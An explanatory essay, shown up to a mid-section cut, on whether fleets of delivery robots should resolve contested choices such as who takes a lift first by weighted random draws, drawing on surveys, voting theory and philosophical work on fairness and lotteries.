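# Randomising a contested robot decision across a deployed fleet

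## A fleet of robots and a question on which people are split

Randomising a robot's decision means programming it to choose by lot between two acceptable actions instead of always taking the same one. The proposal concerns fleets, meaning all the robots whose behaviour one operator or manufacturer sets through shared software. It applies to contested choices, in which both actions are permissible and people disagree because of their values, not facts. If every robot draws with suitable odds, then over thousands of decisions the share of cases in which each action is taken will be about the same as the share of people who favour it. This is a proportional outcome. Most of the direct research on the idea deals with self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. Service robots, which carry meals, parcels and medicines through buildings and along pavements, raise a milder version of the question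 far more often.

The lift example, an invented case, shows the problem. A delivery robot and a resident of an apartment building reach the lift at the same moment. The lift has room for only one of them, so the other must wait for the next ride. The building's manager owns the robot, and a user upstairs is waiting for the delivery. The resident is a bystander, someone affected by the robot who neither owns it nor asked for its service. In a survey of 1,000 people, 52% say the robot should give way and 48% say it should go first. The fleet has 10,000 robots, and each meets this situation once a day.

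If the operator follows the majority everywhere, the robots give way 10,000 times a day and never act on the view of the other 48%. The operator also cannot tell from the survey which view more people hold, because the sampling error with 1,000 respondents is about three percentage points in either direction.

The numbers are made up, but a close split at a lift door is realistic. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, asked 335 people to imagine that they were short of time, had heavy shopping and lived in a high-rise whose one small lift could carry either them or a humanoid delivery robot. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds. When the robot made no request, between 34% and 48% of each experimental group let it go first. When it asked for priority, between 50% and 83% did. Participants were saying what they would do themselves, not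 what robots in general should do. Even so, the share depended heavily on how the robot behaved in the version of the case that people saw, which makes a survey share a risky basis for setting the odds of a draw.

Two details of the lift example matter more than they seem to. The first is that the robot and the resident arrive together. In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 30 people meet a real delivery robot, steered by a researcher, at a lift that only one of them could board. As bystanders, the participants rated the robot's acceptability at 4.10 out of 7 when it cut in ahead of them, 5.20 when it yielded and 5.31 when the two boarded in order of arrival. When the same people took the customer's role, their ratings did not differ significantly between the three behaviours. Where someone was plainly there first, the ordinary norm of queuing already settles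 who boards, so the operator has little reason to draw lots. The second detail is ownership. Answers to Robohub's poll *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*, which had more than 320 respondents, depended on who owned the robot.

### Many encounters, one design choice

Human couriers settle such meetings case by case. One holds the door, another apologises and slips in, and across a city their behaviour varies without anyone planning it. Robots that share software lose this variety. The developer sets their behaviour once and sends it to every building in an update, so one company's decision replaces thousands of small choices by different people.

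Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, provides terms for this change. An artificial agent may act on behalf of a "low-level agent", such as its individual user or the worker it replaces, or a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator who can control many machines at once. The low-level agent faces the problem of what one robot should do at one lift, while the high-level agent has to consider the total effect of what 10,000 robots do at 10,000 lifts. Thoma applies the distinction to risk, arguing that a person facing one gamble may reasonably be cautious, but someone deciding for a great many similar gambles will almost certainly do better by choosing the option with the best average outcome. Proportional outcomes also require the high-level view, because a robot either gives way or doesn't in a single encounter, and a fleet can give way 52% of the time only across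 many encounters.

Thoma also discusses an alternative way to respect disagreement, letting each user choose the ethical settings of their own machine. The company then avoids imposing one view where reasonable people differ. This works badly at the lift because the user's setting would determine how long the resident waits, and the resident has no setting to choose.

Real fleets are already as large as the invented one. According to Yunji Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), an average of about 36,000 of the Chinese company's robots completed at least one task each day. The robots work in hotels, hospitals, factories and apartment buildings. Active robots averaged 74 tasks a day, and the fleet completed 479 million tasks in the half-year. These are the company's own unaudited figures. Yunji has also built lift integration, navigation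 and dispatch into a common mobile base that partner firms use for their own robots. A decision about how that base behaves around lifts could therefore affect robots that other companies sell.

Other operators are smaller. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company has more than 3,000 pavement robots at over 300 locations in eight countries. Serve Robotics (2026) has deployed more than 2,000 robots in the United States, but on an average day in the second quarter of 2026 only 792 of them, including indoor hospital robots, were making deliveries. Only active robots count for a draw, because robots in storage don't encounter people at lifts.

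### A robot programmed from a survey

Researchers have already used a survey to decide what a robot does at a lift. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that tries to involve users, industry and policymakers in robot design, ran the pilot. One of its members, AJung Moon, describes it in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). Eight people answered an online survey about a robot carrying mail. In the scenario, which the initiative sets out in *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, the robot cannot safely share the lift with anyone.

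The survey had twelve versions of the encounter. The mail was urgent or not; the person was inside the lift or waiting for it; and the person had empty hands, carried something heavy or used a wheelchair. For each version, respondents ranked four behaviours by how appropriate they were. The robot could yield and say it would take the next lift, stand there and do nothing, tell the person it had urgent mail and ask them to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether they were in a hurry.

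The combined rankings depended on the urgency of the mail. For urgent mail, opening a dialogue ranked as the most appropriate behaviour and doing nothing as the least, whatever the person's situation. For ordinary mail, respondents wanted the robot to yield to everyone and ranked refusing to yield last.

The team then trained a learning algorithm on these results. It tried out behaviours in the different scenarios, receiving the largest reward for the one respondents had found most appropriate and the largest penalty for the least appropriate. Training continued until the algorithm consistently chose the favoured behaviour. The researchers then installed the trained algorithm on a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. The robot identified the scenario closest to the one in front of it and carried out the favoured response.

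Eight respondents are far too few to show what the public thinks, and the team presented the work as a pilot. It is more useful as an example of how survey results become robot behaviour. The method keeps only the top-ranked action, so the robot always acts the same way whether that action won narrowly or by a wide margin. In the lift example, the same procedure would make the robots take the action with 52% support every time.

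For urgent deliveries, respondents in the pilot preferred that the robot ask whether the person is in a hurry. This also suggests asking before any draw, since the conflict disappears if the resident does not mind waiting. The draw is then only for encounters in which both sides want the lift and neither offers to wait.

### Four ways to act on a split

Under a *fixed rule*, every robot in the fleet takes the same action whenever the contested choice arises. In the lift example, that action would be to give way, since the survey results lean that way. The rule may still distinguish between situations, as the PR2's did between urgent and ordinary mail, as long as every robot makes the same distinctions.

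A *fresh draw* is a new random choice, made with set probabilities each time the case comes up. The robot might generate a whole number from 1 to 100, give way if the number is 52 or lower and otherwise go first. It may therefore let a resident take the lift first on Monday but go ahead of the same resident on Tuesday.

With *fixed assignment*, the operator gives each robot one of the two actions permanently, so 5,200 robots always give way and 4,800 always go first. The shares are right across the whole fleet but wrong inside any one building, and a resident who lives with a robot that always goes first loses every time.

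*Alternation* produces the shares without using chance. Each robot follows a set order, for instance a cycle of 25 encounters in which it gives way 13 times (52%) and goes first 12 times (48%).

Deliberately randomising a decision is different from behaving inconsistently. A delivery robot that usually gives way might sometimes enter the lift because its camera detected the resident too late, or because half the fleet still runs last month's software. A robot like the PR2 might mistake a person carrying a heavy box for one with empty hands and carry out the response meant for an empty-handed person. An onlooker would see variation in each case, but nobody chose the odds, and they may depend on something irrelevant. If the camera does worse in dim light or with dark clothing, the robot will keep taking the lift ahead of the same residents. In a deliberate draw, the operator sets the probabilities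 in advance and can make them independent of anything about the resident.

People seem to see a difference between leaving a result to chance and drawing lots for it. In its *Autonomous car poll* (2014), Robohub asked readers what a car should do if it must hit one of two motorcyclists. Of those who responded, 45% wanted the car to brake and do nothing else, while 3% wanted a random number generator to decide. Both answers leave the victim to luck, but braking is also the ordinary thing to do in an emergency, so we can't attribute the gap to dislike of the generator alone.

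### What may be left to a draw

Both actions must be lawful and safe before the operator puts them into a draw. A robot may draw between entering the lift and waiting for the next one only if the lift can safely hold both the robot and the resident. Whether waiting is safe also depends on what the robot is carrying. Yunji's customers include a hospital in Bangkok where the robots carry medicines and laboratory samples. A delay that would only let a dinner cool in an apartment block could harm a patient there. If a delay could cause such harm, giving way is not an acceptable option, and the hospital needs a rule instead of a draw.

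A random draw is also unsuitable when one side's view would violate someone's rights. The elevator pilot included a person in a wheelchair who is already inside the lift. If the law or the building's rules entitle that person to stay, the robot should not ask them to leave, however many survey respondents think it may. Acting on that opinion with a 48% probability would infringe the right in 48% of cases. Likewise, if a large minority wanted robots to give way to flat owners but not to tenants of a particular nationality, the robots should never act on that prejudice.

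Disagreements about facts are excluded from the draw for a simpler reason, which is that the manager can check the facts. Some of the 48% may want the robot to go first only because they believe the next lift comes within seconds, and the manager can time the lift. A draw suits the disagreement that remains, over whether a person's convenience should always come before a machine's errand.

These conditions leave much to the operator's judgement. Some residents will say that a machine should never make a person wait, and that this is a matter of basic respect rather than a preference to be weighed against others. They would not count the lift example as a contested choice. A draw cannot settle that dispute, because holding one assumes that both actions are permissible.

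### Evidence that comes mostly from cars

Most research that directly addresses randomisation is about self-driving cars. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, studied attitudes toward randomisation in the context of surveys on unavoidable car accidents. They observed that autonomous systems can realistically draw lots, unlike people who must decide at once. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, starts from the finding that many people approve of programming cars to minimise total harm, yet do not want to buy one that would be certain to sacrifice them. Randomising could offer such buyers some protection. Outside traffic, *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for lotteries when more people deserve a good than can receive it. This is closer to the problem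 of who gets a place in a lift, although the paper is about allocating goods among people, not about how a robot should behave.

With service robots, as with cars, one company's software decides many cases, and people who never chose the machine bear some of the results. In *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, Himmelreich argues that even for cars the hard questions lie in mundane situations such as crosswalks, where a city or a society has to agree on answers, and that extreme situations are a distraction.

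The buyer in Bodenschatz's dilemma fears for their life, while the user in the lift example fears a late dinner, so an argument from self-protection has little force in the lift example. Objections that rest on the horror of letting a random number pick a victim are weaker for the same reason. Hardly anyone will be in two unavoidable crashes with self-driving cars, so whoever loses that draw has no later one to make up for it, whereas the resident may meet the robot again the next day.

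## How repeated draws produce proportional outcomes

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives the example of a bloc of 51% of voters who agree with each other in every round. If the most popular option always wins, that bloc decides every case, and the other 49% have no influence except perhaps in breaking ties. A fixed rule at the lift has the same effect. The argument for proportional outcomes is that a view with 52% support should have only slightly more influence than a view with 48%. An operator can achieve this by setting the chance of giving way to 52%, so that about 5,200 decisions a day follow one view and 4,800 follow the other.

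Those figures are averages. Every robot draws separately, so the actual count varies from day to day, and the argument holds only if that variation is small.

### How far a day's share strays from the odds

Let p be the probability that a robot gives way and n the number of draws. If the draws are independent, so that no result has any bearing on another, the share of "give way" decisions has a standard deviation of

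√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard deviation measures how far the share typically is from p. With a large number of draws, the share is within about two standard deviations of p in 95% of cases. For p = 0.52, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at n = 100 and 0.5 points at n = 10,000. The robots in the lift example would therefore give way in about 51% to 53% of their encounters on 95% of days. This assumes that nobody restarts a request to get a second draw, which would shift the shares.

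Because n is under a square root, a hundred times as many draws make the share only ten times as accurate. Drawing lots therefore suits service robots much better than cars. Suppose a carmaker's fleet met ten unavoidable accidents a year and drew lots with the same odds. The standard deviation of the share would be about 16 percentage points, and in an ordinary year one view could easily prevail in seven or eight of the ten cases. A proportional outcome would take decades to appear, and only if the software and public opinion stayed the same throughout.

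### When draws are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption, and even a slight correlation between draws makes the fleet's share vary much more. Let r be the correlation between the draws of any two robots, which is 0 if the draws are independent and 1 if both robots always get the same result. Correlation multiplies the variance of the share (the square of its standard deviation) by 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the multiplier is about 101, and the standard deviation rises from 0.5 points to about 5. The fleet's daily share would then range from about 42% to 62%, as if only 100 robots were drawing independently. If r stays at 0.01, the standard deviation remains near 5 points however many robots are added.

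A shared random seed can produce such a correlation. Software usually generates random numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random, so two robots with the same seed produce the same sequence. Suppose the operator divides the fleet into 100 batches of 100 robots and gives each batch its own seed, shared by every robot in it. If each robot uses one number a day, all 100 robots in a batch give way together or go first together, and the average correlation across the fleet is about 0.01. If all 10,000 robots had the same seed, the whole fleet would give way on about 52% of days and go first on the rest.

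This fault doesn't show in the long-run average. With the 100 batches, the share for a 30-day month would still usually fall within two points of 52% if the draws on different days were independent. The operator would notice the swings only in the daily figures. Giving each robot its own unpredictable seed prevents the problem.

### A correct total and a lopsided building

Even with perfectly independent draws, the fleet's share of "give way" decisions can be close to 52% while a single building's share is far from it. Suppose each robot works alone in one building and has one encounter a day. Over 30 days the fleet makes 300,000 draws, and its share will almost certainly be within half a point of 52%. A single building has only 30 draws, so the standard deviation of its share is about 9 points. In roughly 300 of the 10,000 buildings, the robot will have given way on ten days or fewer. An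 individual resident, who meets the robot even less often, may lose several times in a row.

This kind of imbalance shrinks with time. After a year of daily encounters, most buildings will have shares between 47% and 57%. An imbalance caused by a faulty setting would persist. If half the robots gave way 80% of the time and the other half 24% of the time, the fleet would still average 52%. The operator can detect this fault by comparing buildings. After 30 encounters, their shares should typically differ from 52% by about 9 points if the settings are correct, rather than the 28 points this fault would produce.

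Whether the building's share matters depends on why the operator wants proportionality. If the aim is for the company's overall policy to reflect public opinion, the fleet total is enough. But residents experience only their own lift, and someone whose view loses most of the time there gains nothing from the robots in other cities.

### Survey error near a tie

Draws have a clear advantage when the survey is too close to call. Suppose true support for giving way is 49%, so a slight majority wants the robots to go first. About 26% of surveys with 1,000 respondents would still show a majority for giving way. Under a fixed rule, that mistake reverses all 10,000 decisions a day. With a draw, a survey result of 51% instead of 49% changes the chance of giving way by two percentage points, or about 200 decisions a day.

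The difference also shows up when the operator repeats the survey. If support stayed at 49% and the operator surveyed 1,000 new people each year, the fixed rule's result would reverse from one year to the next nearly 40% of the time, while the odds used in a draw would typically move by about two percentage points.

The argument has a limit, because a mistake near a tie disappoints few extra people. A fixed rule that follows the wrong side pleases 49% of people instead of 51%. The draw prevents the robots' behaviour from changing completely because of which 1,000 people happened to answer the survey. That benefit disappears when opinion is lopsided, because if 80% of people favour giving way, a survey of 1,000 will practically never show a majority against it.

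Surveys can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Babel and colleagues' participants answered very differently depending on whether the robot asked for priority, and surveying more people would not remove that kind of effect. If the wording of the scenario adds ten percentage points to one side, the odds will be off by ten points. A fixed rule would still change outcomes more if those ten points created a false majority.

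### What the average respondent gives up

A draw satisfies fewer people on average than following the majority. Someone who favours giving way sees the robots do so in a share p of cases, and such people make up a share p of respondents. Someone who favours going first gets their way in a share 1 − p of cases, and they make up the remaining 1 − p. The average respondent therefore sees their preferred action in

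p² + (1 − p)²

of cases. Under majority rule the figure is simply p, when p is the majority's share. In the lift example, the draw gives 50.1% and the fixed rule 52%, so the cost is just under two points. If opinion splits 80 to 20, the draw gives 68% and the fixed rule 80%.

If a share p of people hold the majority view, a fixed majority rule gives more people their preferred outcome on average than a proportional draw does, by a margin of (1 − p)(2p − 1). This gap is zero at an exact tie, peaks at 12.5 percentage points when opinion splits 75 to 25, and shrinks again as opinion nears unanimity. At 80 to 20, for example, switching from the fixed rule to a draw changes the outcome in 20% of cases, and each change favours one-fifth of people over the other four-fifths.

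If each satisfied preference counts equally, average satisfaction rises steadily as the majority's action becomes more likely, and it is highest when the robots always take that action. If the minority felt strongly enough to outweigh the majority's numbers, always following the minority would give the highest total. A draw therefore gives a lower total than the better of these two fixed choices, unless the two sides balance exactly. The reason to hold a draw is that it divides satisfaction between the two sides. In the lift example, members of the majority get their way in 52% of cases instead of all of them, while members of the minority get their way in 48% instead of none.

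Proportionality can reduce average satisfaction much less when there are many different issues to decide. Chandak and colleagues tested voting rules on ballots from American general elections, including 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 issues each. One proportional rule, which gives less weight to each further decision that a voter wins, distributed satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option on every issue, and average satisfaction was almost as high. Voters who lost on one issue could win on another, which allowed combinations that suited most people. A single lift with two possible answers allows no such combinations, so the full loss in average satisfaction remains.

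### Exact shares without chance

Fixed assignment and alternation can both match the survey shares more closely than a fresh random draw, but they affect individual buildings very differently.

| Method | Fleet's "give way" share on one day | One building's share after 30 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Usually 51% to 53% | Usually 34% to 70% |
| Fixed assignment | Exactly 52% | Either 0% or 100% |
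| Alternation with staggered starts | Exactly 52% | 50% or 53% |

The table assumes one robot per building and one encounter per robot each day. Fixed assignment depends heavily on the second assumption. If the 5,200 robots that always give way worked in quiet buildings with one encounter a day, and the other 4,800 in busy buildings with two, the fleet would give way in only 35% of encounters. The operator could avoid this by balancing the assignment across busy and quiet buildings. In a hospital with 25 robots, it could also assign 13 to give way and 12 to go first so that people there would meet both kinds, but people in a building with one robot would still meet only one kind.

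Alternation gives each building nearly the right share, as long as the order mixes the two actions evenly. But if all the robots started the 25-encounter cycle at the same place, they would all give way on the first day and all go first on the second, which is the same problem as a shared seed. If the operator instead starts 400 robots at each of the 25 places in the cycle, exactly 5,200 will give way every day.

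A fixed order can interact badly with people's routines. Suppose one resident meets the robot every morning and another meets it every evening, and the robot alternates between giving way and going first, with one extra "give way" in each cycle of 25. The morning resident gets the lift first for 13 days running and then has to wait on each of the next 12, while the evening resident has the same runs in the opposite order. A fresh draw at each meeting avoids this because the outcomes follow no pattern that could line up with a routine.

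Shuffling each cycle is like drawing from a bag with 13 "give way" slips and 12 "go first" slips, without putting them back until the bag is empty. The building's share is exactly 52% after every 25 encounters, and residents can't work out the order except near the end of a bag. The fleet's daily share varies as much as with independent draws, but with 10,000 robots that variation is small. For an operator who cares about proportions inside each building, shuffling seems better than independent draws. The main drawback is that the robot has to keep a record of past encounters.

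### Taking turns and drawing lots in voting theory

Voting theorists have studied the same problem as a series of group decisions. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, use the example of friends who choose a restaurant every week. If they always pick the one with the most votes, a slim majority may choose the restaurant every time. The task is to find a rule that gives each group its share of the decisions over time.

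Chandak and colleagues turn this into a precise requirement. When voters form two opposed camps, a camp with a share α of the voters must get its way in at least α of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number. One method that meets this requirement is Sequential Phragmén, adapted from a method Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the method divides among the voters who support the winning option. In each round, it chooses the option that keeps the heaviest resulting load on any voter as small as possible, so people who have already won many decisions have less influence.

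With 52 voters for giving way and 48 for going first, giving way in the first encounter would put a load of 1/52, or about 0.019, on each of its supporters. Going first would put 1/48, or about 0.021, on each of its supporters, so the robot gives way. In the second encounter, giving way again would raise its supporters' load to about 0.038. Going first would still put only about 0.021 on each of its supporters, so the robot goes first. After 25 encounters, the robot has given way 13 times and gone first 12 times. Everyone's load is then equal, so the cycle starts again. The method produces the alternation described above without anyone designing the cycle in advance.

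*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) strengthens the case for alternation. It shows that with two options, a non-random rule can guarantee proportional shares in every unbroken stretch of decisions, without knowing the total number of decisions in advance. In the lift example, any ten encounters in a row would include at least five in which the robot gives way and at least four in which it goes first. A fresh random draw at each encounter would meet both minimums in only about 46% of such stretches.

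A simpler rule lets voters take turns as dictator. Borodin and Lueger analyse a version in which voters take turns in a fixed order, each deciding the outcome of their own round. No voter can gain by lying, because their answer matters only in that round. After q complete passes through the list, every group has received at least q/(q + 1) of what it is due, so the shortfall shrinks towards zero as q grows.

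Over short periods, the rule can produce outcomes far from the survey's proportions. If the operator used the 1,000 survey respondents as its list, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would complete ten passes daily and match the survey exactly. A single building with one encounter a day would need almost three years for one pass. If the 520 respondents who favour giving way came first on the list, the robot there would give way in every encounter for the first 520 days.

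Random dictatorship replaces the list with a lottery in which the operator picks a respondent at random for each decision and does what that person wants. With two options this is the same as a fresh draw, since the chance of picking someone who favours giving way is 52%. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) summarises Gibbard's well-known result that random dictatorship with equal chances is the only rule that treats all voters alike, gives nobody a reason to lie and never picks an option when another would be better for someone and worse for no one.

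The result applies to choices among three or more options. With only two, majority rule also has all three properties, so Gibbard's theorem is no reason to prefer a draw at the lift. It would matter more for a survey like the Open Roboethics initiative's, in which respondents ranked four behaviours. Under a deterministic rule, a respondent whose favourite was unlikely to win could have a reason to misreport their ranking.

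Proportional rules that keep track of past wins can also give people a reason to lie when there are several issues. Borodin and Lueger describe free-riding, in which a voter hides their support for an option that will win anyway. The rule then treats them as under-represented and gives them extra weight later. A respondent could free-ride if an operator pooled decisions about lifts, doorways and corridors. Free-riding doesn't work with a single question and two answers, because someone who wants the robots to give way can only reduce that answer's share by saying otherwise.

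Economists have long found random dictatorship unattractive. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, report the objections that it leaves too much to chance and that one person's preferences should not settle important decisions for everyone. Both objections are strong if the operator draws one respondent and programs the entire fleet to follow that person. There would be a 48% chance that all 10,000 robots always went first, so each side's chance of winning would be proportional but the outcome would not. If the operator instead draws a respondent at each encounter, the fleet's total varies very little by chance, and no single respondent decides more than one ride in a lift.

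### Averaging preferences into a single rule

Another approach is to learn what people want from many examples and combine their preferences into one model. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car accident. Their system describes each outcome by features such as the number and age of the victims, and each person by the weight they put on each feature. It combines these weights into a single set, and the car chooses the outcome that scores highest under those weights. A delivery robot could use the same method with features such as the urgency of the delivery and whether the resident is carrying something heavy.

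Feffer and colleagues show that averaging the weights of a majority and a minority favours the majority. They represent each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and at a right angle they disagree in half of all cases. The combined rule follows the average arrow, which lies closer to the majority's arrow than the minority's size would justify.

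In their model, averaging gives the minority the least influence when the disagreement is greatest. A minority of 20% prevails in about 16% of disputed cases when the arrows are at a right angle, and in about 6% when they are at 150 degrees, where the groups disagree in five-sixths of cases. It never prevails when the arrows point in exactly opposite directions.

Averaging works less well when people answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own weights so that the average matches what it really wants. If the two groups' reports are stable, meaning neither group could do better by changing its own, the majority wins every disputed case. When the groups are similar in size and strongly opposed, there may be no stable pair of reports. For a minority of 48%, this happens once the angle reaches about 113 degrees. Using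 the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to lie, but the majority then always wins, even when everyone is honest.

The model assumes that everyone within a group thinks alike, but real respondents do not. Chandak and colleagues found a similar tendency in more varied data. They trained a separate model on the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions chosen to produce strong disagreement. They also trained one combined model on equal numbers of answers from every country. In 84% of the decisions, it chose the option that was most popular among the country models. Proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally across the countries.

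A better average can correct the problem when cases vary. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose the angular mean, which minimises the sum of squared angles between the combined arrow and each group's arrow, weighted by group size. They prove that in the long run each group agrees with the resulting rule on at least its proportional share of comparisons. The proof assumes that cases are spread evenly in all directions, but the method also worked in their tests with other distributions. If there are only two groups and their arrows are not exactly opposed, a minority of 20% would prevail in exactly 20% of disputed cases.

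This method is a serious alternative to drawing lots because every decision follows from the features of the case. A robot might go first with an urgent delivery and give way to someone with heavy shopping, and the weights would determine how often each side got what it wanted. The practical gain depends on how much people disagree. In the original Moral Machine data, Baharav and colleagues found respondents' weights so similar that the angular mean and the ordinary average performed almost identically. When they kept only the two features on which opinions varied most, the worst-served respondent got 0.4 times their proportional share of agreement under the ordinary average and 1.9 times under the angular mean.

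The method stops working when the same encounter recurs. As Baharav and colleagues point out, if two groups hold opposite views on a choice between two options, any rule that always gives the same answer leaves one group with nothing. The lift example is such a case. A well-chosen fixed rule can share out the decisions when the residents and deliveries differ in ways that people care about, but when an ordinary dinner delivery meets an ordinary resident day after day, the robots have to take turns or draw lots to give both views a share.

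## The case for giving each side a chance

The second argument for drawing lots is that it is fairer to the people in each encounter. The resident and the user waiting upstairs both want the ride, but only one can have it. A draw gives both of them a chance, which a fixed rule does not. This argument doesn't depend on fleet totals, so it would apply equally to an operator with a single robot.

### Claims and surrogate satisfaction

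An influential version of this case comes from the philosopher John Broome. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out his theory of fairness. There can be many reasons to give someone a good, for instance that it would benefit them or help others. Some of these reasons are duties we owe to the person herself, which Broome calls claims. Sick people have a claim to see a doctor, and children have a claim to their parents' attention. Needing something does not always give a person a claim to it. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she once helped, but very few other people owe her an onion.

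In Broome's theory, fairness depends on how well each person's claim is satisfied compared with other people's. Equal claims require equal treatment, and unequal claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a ride and the lift leaves empty, the result is perfectly fair but wasteful. Broome accepts that the benefit of using the lift can outweigh a loss of fairness.

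Suppose the operator compares the two claims and gives the ride to whoever has the slightly stronger one. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, so the person who loses can still ask what the operator did about the duty it overrode. If only benefits mattered, the decision would be sensible, because the comparison would already have taken full account of the smaller benefit.

A ride can't be split between two people with equal claims to it, but the operator can hold a lottery that gives each an equal chance, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction". This is second best, because only one person gets the ride, but Piller explains that it is fairer than giving the ride to one of them without a lottery, since both had the same chance. Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If people with equal claims must get equal chances, he finds it implausible that someone with a slightly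 weaker claim should get no chance at all. This leads to a weighted lottery, in which the person with the stronger claim has a higher chance but not a certainty.

In the lift example, the competing claim belongs to the user, not the robot, because nobody owes a ride to a machine. If the user also lives in the building and helps to pay for the lift, the two people seem to have equal claims to it, and Broome's theory supports a draw with equal odds. But perhaps the user only has a claim to receive dinner within a reasonable time. Waiting for the next ride would not violate that claim, so the robot should give way. Broome's theory can't settle which claim the user has because, as Piller notes, it leaves open what people have claims to.

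Repeated encounters also change what fairness requires. If the same resident and user compete for the lift day after day, Broome's reasoning favours taking turns over a fresh draw each time, because turns give both of them actual rides, which are better than chances. The case for a draw is strongest when the two are unlikely to compete again, because neither can expect a later turn.

### How many people are on each side

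A crash may threaten one person on one side and five on the other. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek argues that the difference in numbers does not matter in itself. If he could save only one of two groups, he would flip a coin, because he thinks giving each person the same chance of survival best expresses equal concern and respect. He presents this more as what he would do than as a duty for everyone.

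Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. He still thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs fairness here.

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding proposes a rule for self-driving cars that lies between these positions. She argues that automatically killing one person to spare five is unethical because it ignores that person's interests. Her rule divides the risk of harm among everyone exposed to it, so a car will probably, but not automatically, kill fewer people.

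A lottery with one ticket per person would fit that description. With one person on one side and five on the other, the car would draw one of six tickets and spare the side that the ticket holder is on. Each of the five would survive with a probability of 5/6, and the one with a probability of 1/6. The average number of deaths would be

(5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 5) ≈ 1.67

compared with 3 for a coin toss and 1 for a rule of always sparing the five. The single person would still face five times the risk of anyone in the larger group, but would not be certain to die.

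A coin toss and a lottery can give different odds at the lift. If three residents are waiting and one user has ordered dinner, the robot gives way 50% of the time under a coin toss and 75% of the time under a lottery with one ticket per person. With one resident and one user, both methods give 50%. Neither produces the survey's 52%, because both count the people affected by the decision rather than the people who have an opinion about it.

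Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to weight a lottery by the number of people on each side. In *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, Saunders (2009) defends weighting against objections from the philosophers Scanlon and Hirose. He also argues for it on the basis of fairness and Pareto-optimality, the condition that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

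### Whether a chance is worth anything

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone has a duty to hold a lottery, even when two people have equal claims to rescue. His main target is surrogate satisfaction. Saunders has argued that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning replies with an example about several hungry people and one can of food. If everyone receives a can opener before the can is allocated, each person has a reason to want one, because they can't use the can without it. But this leaves nobody better off than handing over a single opener with the can, since those who get no food gain nothing from their openers. He suggests that chances may likewise matter only as steps towards the good itself.

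He then compares two ways of choosing between castaways. In one, the rescuer holds a fair lottery. In the other, the rescuer saves the person whose name is already on a piece of paper, and the castaways don't know whose it is. From a castaway's point of view, both offer a 50% prospect of survival. Treating the lottery's chance as an additional benefit would count the same prospect twice.

A resident who loses the draw waits just as long as one who never had a chance, which is a strong objection to treating a chance as a small portion of the good. But the argument for lotteries doesn't depend on that idea. On Piller's account, a lottery is fairer because it treats the claimants equally in one respect, whether or not the losers are better off for it. The disagreement is then about whether equal chances are a relevant kind of equality, which equal numbers of can openers clearly are not. Equal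 chances are a more plausible candidate, because a person's chance is the likelihood that their claim will be satisfied.

The example of the name on the paper is also a poor model for a robot that people meet repeatedly. The castaways don't know whom the rescuer has chosen, but a resident will soon discover that the robot always goes first. After that, the resident knows that the fixed rule gives them no chance of winning.

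Henning considers another defence of lotteries, that they keep prejudice out of the decision. He answers that a rescuer can avoid prejudice without giving people equal chances. The rescuer could save the person whose birthday comes next, or simply pick someone, without implying that one life is worth more than another.

An arbitrary choice works less well in a fleet, where it applies again and again. Suppose the robots gave way only to residents of even-numbered flats. The flat number would be as harmless a criterion as a birthday in a single encounter, but someone in flat 7 would lose every time for as long as the operator used the software. Leaving the choice to human couriers would not solve the problem either. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, by Jain, Creel and Wilson, rejects human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomisation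 because social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

Henning accepts that lotteries can be a practical way to reach a decision and can relieve people of a hard choice. If he is right, an operator may draw lots at the lift but does no wrong by choosing in some other impartial way.

### From claims to a weighted lottery

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory into two conditions that an algorithm can meet. People with stronger claims must have a greater chance of receiving the good, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Always giving the good to the person with the strongest claim fails the second condition, and a lottery with equal odds fails the first whenever claims differ in strength.

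The simplest lottery that meets both conditions gives each person a chance equal to their claim's share of the total. If c₁ is the strength of the resident's claim and c₂ that of the user's, the robot gives way with probability

c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

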